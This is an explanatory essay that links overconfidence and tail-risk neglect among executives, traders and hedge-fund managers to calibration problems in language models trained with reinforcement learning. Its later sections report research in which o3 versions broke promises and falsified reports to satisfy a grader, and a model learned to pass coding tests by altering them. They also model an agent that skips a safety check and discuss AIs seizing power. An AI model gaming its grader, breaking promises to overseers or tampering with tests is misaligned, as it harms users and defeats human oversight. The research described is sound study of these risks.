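Ben-David and colleagues note that the executives were about as overconfident as people in other researchers' earlier experiments, which were mostly with students, who had no such career. They tested whether weak numeracy caused the executives' overconfidence by asking how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if it doubled every year. Executives whose guesses were further from the answer, 20, did not give narrower ranges.

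Some of this apparent overconfidence may come from how researchers ask the question. A post co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern points out that people look far more overconfident when they give ranges than when researchers ask for their beliefs in other ways. The post suggests that people give up some accuracy to be more informative. A range of −40% to 60% for next year's return is very likely to be right, but it tells the listener almost nothing. If executives narrow their ranges to be useful, those ranges exaggerate their confidence.

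Selection could also produce overconfident executives, even if success doesn't change anyone's confidence. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory by Goel and Thakor in which overconfident managers take large risks and end up either at the top or out of a job, while others settle in the middle. A survey of people who have already reached the top cannot distinguish this explanation from Gervais and Odean's. Researchers would need to measure managers' confidence before and after they succeeded.

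### How people perceive and react to rare losses

Narrow ranges reflect a general failure to allow for surprises. Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford propose a tendency specific to rare events, outlier blindness, which makes unfamiliar outcomes seem less extreme than they were. The brain can distinguish only a limited number of levels of any quantity, so it is efficient to use most of them for common values. Their model places each outcome on an internal scale, with some random noise. The further apart two outcomes are on the scale, the easier they are to distinguish.

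In one version of the model, the slope of the internal scale at each outcome is proportional to how common that outcome is. If daily returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, the gap between a flat day and a 1% fall takes up 34% of the scale. The gap between a 4% fall and a 5% fall takes up about 0.003%, so an investor would hardly notice the difference.

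The researchers tested this without involving anyone's attitude to money by having 63 students judge which of two rectangles was the darker shade of grey. The students spent 40 rounds looking at shades from one part of the range, then compared two shades from well outside it. At another point, they compared the same two shades after 40 rounds of similar ones. They were right 79% of the time when the shades were familiar and 61% when they were outliers, and 60 of the 63 students did worse with outliers. The effect disappeared in a version with only three rounds of preparation, too few for students to form expectations.

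The experiment is good evidence that people discriminate poorly between unfamiliar values. It is weaker evidence about crashes, because the students judged shades of grey rather than financial losses and did not have to say how extreme anything was. The theory also gives no special role to success, since a long calm period should dull a trader's perception of a crash whether she made or lost money in that period. The theory applies mainly when people learn the odds from experience, so telling traders the odds in plain figures might help.

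Corgnet, Cornand and Hanaki (2020), in *Tail events, emotions and risk taking*, used real money to study how people behave after a rare loss. In each of 300 rounds, 86 participants could bid for an asset that usually paid between 10 and 50 cents but had a 0.66% chance of losing €10. The asset was worth about 23 cents on average. Participants bid with €12 they had earned in an earlier session, so two €10 losses would typically bankrupt them.

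Participants who saw the loss happen while they did not own the asset tended to bid less afterwards, as one would expect if they were learning sensibly. But loss-averse participants who suffered the loss tended to bid more, especially if sensors on their fingers had picked up a strong emotional reaction. Corgnet and colleagues compare this to traders who increase their positions to win back what they have lost. Here failure leads to more risk-taking, the reverse of Gervais and Odean's account. Ignorance of the odds probably doesn't explain the higher bids, since before the experiment participants' median estimate of the chance of a loss was 1.2%, nearly twice the true figure. The rules may have contributed, because participants who went bankrupt did not have to repay all the money the experimenters had lent them.

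Research on beta, which measures how much a portfolio moves with the market, offers a more direct sign of a blind spot. A portfolio with a beta of 1 falls by 10% on average when the market falls by 10%. In a column for *Investment Officer*, the finance academic Gertjan Verdickt reported that more than 800 financial professionals had underestimated their exposure to falling markets. The original study, *Beliefs about beta* (Merkle and Ungeheuer, 2025), consists of four large online experiments, one of them with professionals.

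Some participants chose a portfolio from the 30 large American companies in the Dow Jones, and others received a random one. They then estimated how it would perform if the market rose or fell by various amounts. The correct average beta was 1 in both directions. Participants who had chosen their own stocks gave estimates that implied a beta of about 0.8 in rising markets and only 0.5 in falling ones, so they expected to lose about 10% if the market fell by 20%. Merkle and Ungeheuer found nothing in historical returns to justify this. According to Verdickt, the professionals estimated their overall beta somewhat better but showed the same imbalance between gains and losses.

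This error goes in one direction, towards underestimating losses, unlike the executives' narrow ranges. Merkle and Ungeheuer compared people who chose their stocks with people who did not, rather than good investors with bad ones. Those who chose had only just done so and had no winning record with those stocks, so choosing the stocks seems enough to make a portfolio look safer than it is.

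## The view that reinforcement learning makes language models overconfident

Researchers can train copies of the same language model on different rewards and compare how confident the copies become, whereas nobody can rerun a trader's career to find out whether success made her overconfident.

Developers usually train models to reason on problems with known answers, such as math problems. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Critics argue that this reward leads to overconfidence because reporting doubt does not increase it.

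### Why guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing then earns more on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above zero. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each of 1,000 hard questions, guessing on all of them earns about 100 points and produces about 900 wrong answers.

The reward also does not depend on any confidence the model states. A right answer earns 1 point whether the model adds "99% sure" or "10% sure". So this reward would not correct an already overconfident model, but that alone does not explain why training would make the problem worse.

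A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme by Adam Kalai and colleagues in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence above which answering scores better on average than abstaining. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while a model with a 60% chance loses 0.6 points.

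Penalising wrong answers can also change which model ranks first. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge whose index penalises wrong answers but not refusals. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly (68%), but Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54 to Claude Fable 5.1's 46. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.1 got 22% of the questions wrong and Gemini 4 Carbon at most 12%.

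### How GRPO distorts forecasts

A training method can cause overconfidence even if the reward favours honesty. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to forecast yes-or-no events that depended partly on chance. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, this reward gives forecasters their best average score when they state the true probability.

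The problem with GRPO again comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group of sixteen attempts produces eight forecasts of 70% and eight of 99%. All sixteen are scored against the same outcome.

| | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for forecasting 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
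| Reward for forecasting 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |
| GRPO score for forecasting 70% | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| GRPO score for forecasting 99% | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The honest forecast scores higher on average, because a forecast of 99% loses many points when the event does not happen. But the division turns gaps of 3.4 points and 0.35 points into the same gap of 2. The outcome then depends only on how often each forecast wins, and 99% wins 70% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a forecast of 1% for a crash would beat an honest forecast of 5% in nineteen groups out of twenty.

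The distortion is weaker when a group contains many different forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec found almost no distortion when the forecasts were spread evenly from 1% to 99%. It grew as the forecasts bunched together and grew further as they became more extreme, so overconfidence led to more overconfidence.

The first test was a simulation with 20 categories of event, each with its own probability. After training with GRPO, the model forecast 1% for every category with a true chance below 50% and 99% for every category above it. An event with a 40% chance got the same forecast as one with a 5% chance.

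Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, on real biology experiments to forecast whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a group of other genes. They measured the expected calibration error by grouping forecasts by probability and averaging the gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened. The error was 29 percentage points with GRPO and 4 percentage points without the division.

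Two other training methods, PPO and RLOO, also had errors of about 0.04. PPO compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, and RLOO compares it with the average reward of the other attempts, but neither divides by the standard deviation. Models trained with each method picked the likelier outcome 67% or 68% of the time, so removing the division did not reduce accuracy.

A careful developer would probably have got a better result from GRPO. The GRPO model's reward on held-out data began falling early, which is usually a reason to stop, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where its forecasts would settle. They also used equal numbers of experiments with and without a strong effect, although strong effects are naturally rare for most of the traits they studied, so the biology experiment doesn't test forecasts of rare events.

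### Before and after training on mathematics

The division may not be the only cause of overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of GRPO with the ordinary reward of 1 or 0. They trained Qwen3-8B, a somewhat larger model, on mathematics and tested it on five sets of problems. They measured its confidence in two ways, by using the probabilities it gave to its own words and by asking it for a figure.

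| Average over five tests | Before | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Word probabilities** | | |
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Overconfidence | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| **Stated confidence** | | |
| Accuracy | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence | 0.426 | 0.363 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the training makes calibration worse, mainly because the model's average confidence, judged by its word probabilities, rose from about 88% to over 98%. But accuracy also rose, by about eleven points, and calibration error fell on both measures. The overconfidence results include only groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy. In those results, the model became more overconfident in its word probabilities but less so in its stated confidence, which a user would see, though it was still very overconfident.

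Ma and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the lack of any reward for variety. A model that always gives the same right answer earns the maximum, so they argue that training pushes all its probability onto one answer, and that the model can then be just as certain of wrong answers on unfamiliar problems. But spreading the probability over several right answers would earn just as much, so the reward allows this outcome but doesn't require it. They also prove that raising accuracy conflicts with improving calibration in an overconfident model, assuming that its right answers tend to be its more confident ones. However, the proof treats accuracy as fixed when it measures the calibration gap, even though the same training raises accuracy.

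Other kinds of training may have a clearer effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that turning base models into chat assistants improved accuracy but worsened calibration, though that process involves more than reinforcement learning.

Ma and colleagues' proposed fix, DCPO, separates the two goals. The model writes its answer and then its confidence. The reward for being right affects only the words of the answer, and a separate reward affects only the words that state the confidence. The confidence reward depends on how close the stated figure is to a target that combines whether this attempt was right with the share of attempts in its group that were right. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128.

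Tan and colleagues object that this confidence reward does not necessarily favour honesty. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time, and the target confidence is an equal blend of the attempt's own result and the group's accuracy. The target is then 85% after a right answer and 35% after a wrong one. Because the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, the model does best by always stating 85%, though it is right only 70% of the time. DCPO's good results suggest that this flaw was not serious in practice.

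### Paying for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to the usual reward. In their method, RLCR, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

E[R] = p² − (q − p)².

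Under this reward, a model with probability p of being right earns the most on average by stating p as its confidence. It then earns p², which rises with p, so it should also give the answer most likely to be right. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.36 by stating 60% and only 0.20 by stating 100%.

Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, and tested them on that set and six others.

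| | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the ordinary reward reduced calibration error on the kind of question the model had practised, where accuracy rose a lot, but increased it on unfamiliar questions, where accuracy hardly changed. This is better evidence that the ordinary reward can cause harm than a rise in confidence alone would be. The division in GRPO cannot have caused the increase in error, because Damani and colleagues had removed it.

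The ordinary reward also left the model's confidence on HotpotQA uninformative. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence only 50% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 69% for RLCR. Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a figure helped little, reducing its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR also cut calibration error on mathematics, from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). The models were still overconfident on unfamiliar questions, and they sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

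### What the repair costs

Researchers disagree about whether RLCR reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues report that it averaged 56.5% on their mathematics tests, against 60.4% for GRPO. But the GRPO model scored only 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, which is a fairer comparison. RLCR beat that version of GRPO on three of the five tests and did worse on the other two, which come from a competition that sets only thirty problems a year. The loss looks larger in programming, where accuracy on one benchmark fell from 32.0% to 26.7%.

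The details of training may explain some of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR pushed stated confidence towards extreme values, as Bereket and Leskovec's work would lead us to expect if Ma's team kept GRPO's division. Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model without that division and found that RLCR's reward kept its accuracy within about two points of what it reached with the ordinary reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that another method, CREDO, improved both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming.

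The weight of the penalty also matters. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong and stating zero confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained with only this penalty, accuracy fell to almost zero. If the penalty counts double in the RLCR formula, an honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. Deliberate failure earns zero, so it is the better choice on hard questions. In one experiment with this doubled penalty, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest.

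A model's starting habits can also make overconfidence harder to correct. If it almost always states 95% confidence, there are few lower figures for training to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes first teaching the model to state a wider range of figures, based on its own results over repeated attempts. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

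On this evidence, the overconfidence comes from particular rewards and training methods rather than from capability itself. Developers can remove much of it, sometimes with no loss of accuracy and sometimes with a loss of a few points. However, these experiments used small models, and the developers of the largest models do not usually publish enough to show which rewards they use.

### Predicting their own success

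A model's confidence matters most before it acts, when it can still decide not to. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked released models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, but GPT and Llama models showed no trend.

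The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts. Completing a task earned $1 and failing cost $1, and they chose tasks so that the model could do about half of them. On average, a model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing, while one that accepted only the tasks it could do would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Each model had access to the results of its earlier contracts.

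Some models learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and roughly broke even. Even the models that learned remained overconfident, and they improved mostly by accepting fewer contracts rather than by choosing better ones.

The models' choices were close to rational given their own estimates of their chances. Several were averse to risk, so a small fall in confidence made them turn down many more contracts. The models' losses therefore came mostly from mistaken beliefs about their chances, not from a large appetite for risk.

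Working through longer tasks did not generally make models less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software problems and asked them to estimate their chance of success again after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length were no better at predicting their success than the others, which is some evidence against the idea that reasoning brings self-knowledge. But the models differed in many ways besides their reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

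### Models from 2026

Newer models are sometimes well calibrated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. In the July tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by only 0.1 points, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7.

Results on easy tasks are similar. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98% and was right 97% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 stated 89% and was also right 97% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98% but was right only 84% of the time.

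Models performed much worse on problems at the edge of their abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Removing unsuitable entries left 87 problems. The model's average estimate of its chance of success was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%.

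The model's estimates still contained useful information. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A calibrated model would have passed this test even though it chose the problems itself. But the test leaves out problems to which the model gave less than a 50% chance, so it cannot show whether the model underestimates its chances on those.

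Comparisons between stronger and weaker models also give mixed results. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of succeeding at command-line tasks. The strongest, GLM-5.2, was overconfident by 13 points on the easier of two benchmarks, while the small Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38. But *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that two GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident than specialised systems when spotting false statements in AI output. On one type of error, GPT-6 Luna was right less than half the time when it stated 95% confidence.

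These results do not support a general rule that greater capability makes models either more or less overconfident. The type and difficulty of the task seem to matter at least as much as capability.

### Confidence about rare failures

Good average calibration on exam questions is not evidence that a model judges rare disasters well. Suppose a model is 99.9% sure that each of its actions is safe, but only 98% of them are. It has underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of twenty, yet its calibration error is only 0.019, lower than RLCR's best result.

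RLCR would do little to correct this mistake, because its Brier penalty for the false confidence averages only about 0.0004 points. A logarithmic penalty would average about 0.04, over a hundred times as much, because it rises steeply when a model fails after giving failure almost no probability. But Damani and colleagues proved that simply adding a logarithmic penalty to the usual reward can let a model earn more by deliberately answering wrong.

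One of Tan and colleagues' schemes avoids this problem by giving a model that states confidence q a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. This keeps the heavy penalty for near-certain mistakes without rewarding deliberate failure. In the example, false confidence would again lower the average reward by about 0.04 points. When the scheme was tested on a small Qwen model, accuracy fell by less than three points on three datasets, but it fell from 53% to 33% on the easier problems of a fourth. The model got many of these questions wrong, so it is unclear whether the same reward would teach it to distinguish a 2% risk from a 0.1% one.

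## The view that agents are rewarded for ignoring rare losses

A manager can know exactly how likely a disaster is and still ignore it, because someone else will bear the loss. On this view, hidden tail risk comes from how firms and investors pay people, rather than from luck or overconfidence. Teaching the manager to judge risk better wouldn't help, because she already judges it well.

### A bonus that shares gains but not losses

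Hedge fund managers typically keep 20% of the excess returns they generate, as Young (2008) points out in *Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency*, but they don't refund 20% of the losses. If X is the fund's profit for the year, the bonus is 0.2 × max(X, 0).

Suppose a manager has no skill and her fund is equally likely to gain or lose $10 million. The fund's average profit is zero, but her bonus, which is 20% of any profit, averages 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = $1 million. If she triples her bets, the fund gains or loses $30 million and her bonus averages $3 million. Greater variance raises her average pay because she shares in the larger gains but not in the larger losses. If profits follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, her investors pay her an average bonus of 0.2σ/√(2π), or about 0.08σ, entirely out of their own money.

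The same formula rewards a manager for risking rare losses. Suppose her fund sells insurance against a crash that has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost the fund L dollars. At a fair price, the fund earns L/19 in each calm year and breaks even on average. Her bonus averages 0.95 × 0.2 × L/19, or 0.01L, a year, so she earns ten times as much by risking $1 billion as by risking $100 million. Young notes that managers collect this pay before the fund collapses.

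The formula leaves out what the manager herself would lose in a collapse, such as future fees, her reputation and any of her own money in the fund. How much the prospect of those losses restrains her is an empirical question.

### Fake alpha

Alpha is the part of a fund's return that exceeds fair compensation for its risk, and investors treat it as a sign of skill. In *Bankers' pay is deeply flawed*, Rajan (2008) argued that bankers often fake alpha by taking hidden tail risks. His example was Morgan Stanley, which announced a $9.4 billion charge for losses in one quarter but increased its bonus pool by 18%. The bank justified the increase by saying that many employees had had an excellent year. That may have been true, so although the example shows that a huge loss barely affected pay, it doesn't show that anyone took the risk to earn a bonus.

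*Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (Di Maggio, 2015) offers a model of why star managers in particular might ignore rare losses. In the model, investors judge a manager's skill from past returns. Managers with middling reputations work to improve them, and those with poor reputations cannot attract money. Stars already have investors' trust, so they exploit it for short-term gain.

Managers in the model can protect investors against a disaster or earn a premium by leaving them exposed. Protection lowers returns in normal times, which makes a manager look less skilled. If investors would pull their money out of every fund after a crash, a manager gains nothing from having been careful. Even if they would reward the few who had prepared for it, he may prefer the premium. A better reputation also increases the premium a manager can earn, which improves his returns and, in turn, his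 reputation.

This is the most direct argument that the most admired managers expose investors to the most tail risk, but it is a theory rather than a finding. The model in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) instead predicts that "fallen stars", managers who showed early promise and then had disappointing returns, are especially prone to gambling.

In a simplified version of that model, a manager can secretly choose any pattern of gains and losses. Her best choice is to sell disaster insurance and add random noise to the returns so that investors can't work out what she is doing. She is most tempted to do this when she is impatient and when a good record would attract much more money to manage.

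### Can a better contract solve the problem?

Many hedge funds use a high-water mark, so the manager earns a bonus only on profits above the fund's previous peak. Makarov and Plantin found that this removes the incentive to gamble if investors don't move money in or out in response to performance. The high-water mark generally fails if investors add money after good returns and withdraw it after bad ones, because a lucky gamble then increases the manager's future fees.

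Makarov and Plantin propose delaying the manager's pay, with payment dates that depend on her cumulative performance. Gambling can mislead investors only for a while, so a long enough delay removes the benefit. The promised pay must also keep up with what she could earn elsewhere, or she will renegotiate.

Rajan similarly proposed holding back a large part of bonuses until the results of the risks were known. For rare losses, that could take a very long time. If a crash has a 5% chance each year, a three-year delay has only a 14% chance of including one. The delay would have to be 14 years for the chance to pass one half, and few employees would wait that long for a bonus.

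Another option is to make managers share the losses. In a 2005 speech that the IMF (2015) summarises, Rajan suggested requiring top managers to invest perhaps 10% of their pay in the assets they manage, and to leave it there until a year after they quit. He warned that this wouldn't solve the whole problem, since the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management failed even though its managers had large stakes in it. That case counts against the view that bad incentives explain everything, because those managers lost heavily themselves.

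### Professionals who fall behind

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Delegated Decision Making and Social Competition in the Finance Industry*, tested how 965 finance professionals took risks with other people's money. In the online part, 805 professionals played in groups of six. A computer gave each player a random starting sum between $31.50 and $54, which determined the player's rank. Each then chose between a guaranteed $2.25 and a lottery with a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. The lottery is also worth $2.25 on average, so it adds risk without raising the average payoff.

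Some professionals played for themselves and others for real clients, who had put in their own money. The table gives the share of professionals at the top and bottom of the ranking who would choose the lottery, calculated from the statistical model Kirchler and colleagues fitted to the choices.

| Whose money was at stake | Ranked first | Ranked last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The professional's | 45% | 67% |
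| A client's, with the professional sharing the result | 47% | 62% |
| The same, with a reminder about the client | 53% | 66% |
| A client's, with a reminder and fixed pay of $45 | 58% | 62% |

Professionals took more risk when they were behind, although the ranking had no effect on their pay. Under fixed pay, the remaining difference was small enough to be chance, and Kirchler and colleagues conclude that the effect disappeared. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the effect was weaker under fixed pay than in the otherwise identical version above it, but a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that this weakening could also be chance.

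In the online study, professionals whose pay varied shared their clients' losses as well as their gains, so the study did not test a one-sided bonus. The professionals' own willingness to take financial risks helped predict their choices, but their beliefs about their clients' willingness did not.

A laboratory study with the other 160 professionals tested something closer to a one-sided bonus. Each invested €2,000 belonging to two clients over eight periods, and could borrow to put up to 200% of it in a risky asset. In one version, professionals competed in groups of four for prizes of €90, €50, €10 and €10. The bottom two earned €10 however badly their clients did, so someone in last place had nothing to lose by gambling. Professionals in the bottom half of the ranking raised their share in the risky asset by 23 percentage points relative to the leaders. When pay was fixed at €40, being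 behind had no clear effect. Only 52 people took part in the competitive version, and Kirchler and colleagues warn against reading too much into the results.

These experiments support the idea that pay and competition can lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. But the online lottery had a one-in-four chance of a loss, which is not rare. The people who took the extra risk were also losing, so their behavior is not evidence that top performers, who had a lead to protect, neglect risk.

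### Hedge funds after good and bad half-years

Real funds show a more complicated pattern. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Andrews and Gadgil, 2024) uses confidential regulatory filings covering 10,274 fund-years from 2013 to 2022. It ranks funds by their returns from January to June, then measures how much each fund's volatility (the standard deviation of its monthly returns) changed in the second half of the year.

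The worst-performing fifth of funds raised their volatility by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the middle three-fifths, and the best fifth raised theirs by about 0.2 points. These changes are modest compared with the average volatility of 4%. The increase among the worst funds was larger when investors could withdraw their money within a month, which suggests that managers were gambling to keep their clients.

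The result for the best funds is less consistent. They clearly raised their volatility in five of the ten years but cut it in 2022, when the worst funds raised theirs by 1.5 points. An earlier study by Stephen Brown and colleagues found that successful hedge funds reduced their risk and that poor performers hardly changed theirs. Andrews and Gadgil suggest the difference may come from the data, since the earlier study used a commercial database in which funds chose what to report.

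Some of the pattern may also be a statistical artefact. Naturally volatile funds are more likely to finish in either the top or the bottom fifth, so an extreme result could predict high volatility later in the year even if no manager changed anything. Andrews and Gadgil control for measured volatility in the first half, but that doesn't fully solve the problem because six monthly returns are too few to measure volatility precisely. The artefact would not easily explain why the worst funds changed more than the best.

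If managers took risks because others would bear the losses, those with their own money in the fund should have been more careful. Among the worst funds, a manager's stake made no clear difference. Among the best, managers with a stake seem to have raised volatility more than those without one, although the evidence is weak. One-sided pay is hard to reconcile with that pattern, but confidence after a good run or real skill could explain it.

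Concern for survival may restrain managers' risk-taking. In *Risk-taking behavior of Commodity Trading Advisors*, Cai, Jiang and Molyboga studied managers' returns from 1994 to 2014 and found that managers increased risk after poor results mainly when they had little reason to worry about survival. Managers who used algorithms to trade did so less.

All this evidence is about volatility, which stays low for sellers of crash insurance until the crash, so these studies could miss the managers Rajan had in mind. Makarov and Plantin cite research by Jiang and Kelly that found significant tail risk in many hedge funds, but that research doesn't establish the managers' motives either.

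### An AI agent with a one-sided reward

An AI agent can face the same problem even though it earns no salary. Suppose it can choose between two methods. Method A completes 90% of tasks and never causes damage. Method B skips a safety check and completes 92%, but each attempt has a 1% chance of causing damage that cancels out the value of 1,000 completed tasks.

| | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
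| Average score if the grader counts completions | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Average value to the user | 0.90 | 0.92 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.08 |

A grader that counts only completions will score B higher, although B does far more harm than good. More practice would not correct this, because B would still earn the higher reward even if the agent had caused thousands of accidents in training and knew the 1% figure exactly. In the selection problem, accidents are missing from the record, whereas here they can be recorded and still have no effect on the score.

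A more capable agent is more likely to discover shortcuts such as B, but also more likely to find a safe way to complete 92% of tasks. The grader scores both at 0.92, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the safe one.

The example assumes that the agent pursues what the grader rewards. The agent might instead learn to do what its developers want, even where the grader doesn't check.

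### Do models follow the grader or the developer?

Højmark and colleagues tested this in the experiment on OpenAI's o3 mentioned earlier, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). To change the model's beliefs about its grader, they trained copies of four versions of o3, from early to late in its training, on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy might learn that its grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and another copy would learn the reverse. A model that cares only about what its developers want should follow the leadership in both cases.

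The researchers put these beliefs in the documents rather than in the prompt because a model might recognise an instruction there as a test. They used three harmless choices of coding style and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the shift towards the grader in later versions was much larger than any shift among the other authorities, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

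They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the opposite.

| Share that broke the promise | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
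| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so reading that the grader rewarded finishing hardly changed its behaviour. Its behaviour changed a great deal when it read that the grader rewarded honesty. A similar pattern appeared when a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

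Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tests by altering them. On one choice of coding style, changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose much less, from 2 points to 15.

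This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to put what its grader rewards ahead of what its developers want. In one transcript, the late version of o3 recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, reasoned that the grader would fail an unfinished task, and broke its promise. But Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript because it was striking, and the o3 versions came from a single run without safety training, so the public version might behave differently. The tasks were also mostly short programming exercises, and none tested whether a model would risk a rare, large loss to earn a higher reward.

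Incidents outside such experiments are harder to interpret. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Such reports establish what a model did but can't show whether it was pursuing a reward, misunderstood the situation or failed to notice the risk. In an earlier set of incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, so it had reason to think its actions couldn't harm anyone.

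### Changing the reward

Developers can change a model's reward much more easily than investors can rewrite a manager's contract. In the example of the two methods, they would not need to know exactly how much damage an accident does. In every hundred tasks, B completes two more than A and causes one accident, so any penalty larger than two tasks would make A the better choice. Detecting the damage is harder. If the grader notices only one accident in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20 tasks, and no penalty works for accidents that the grader never notices.

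A more ambitious idea is to make the model itself averse to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Such a system would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The proposal recommends aiming for the formula

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the system's wealth and α determines how strongly it avoids risk. If α is 0.01, the certain $40 is worth 0.33 and the gamble only 0.32.

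The main purpose is to discourage AI systems with bad goals from trying to seize power. With α at 0.01, a system would prefer a 51% chance of being paid about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling unlimited wealth. Developers could then buy its cooperation cheaply, as long as it thought payment was more likely than a successful rebellion.

This would not by itself stop an agent from choosing method B, because the proposal concerns risks to the AI's own resources, and the accident harms the user. If the agent earns $1 for each completed task and pays nothing for damage, B gives it a better chance of earning the dollar, so it would choose B however risk-averse it is.

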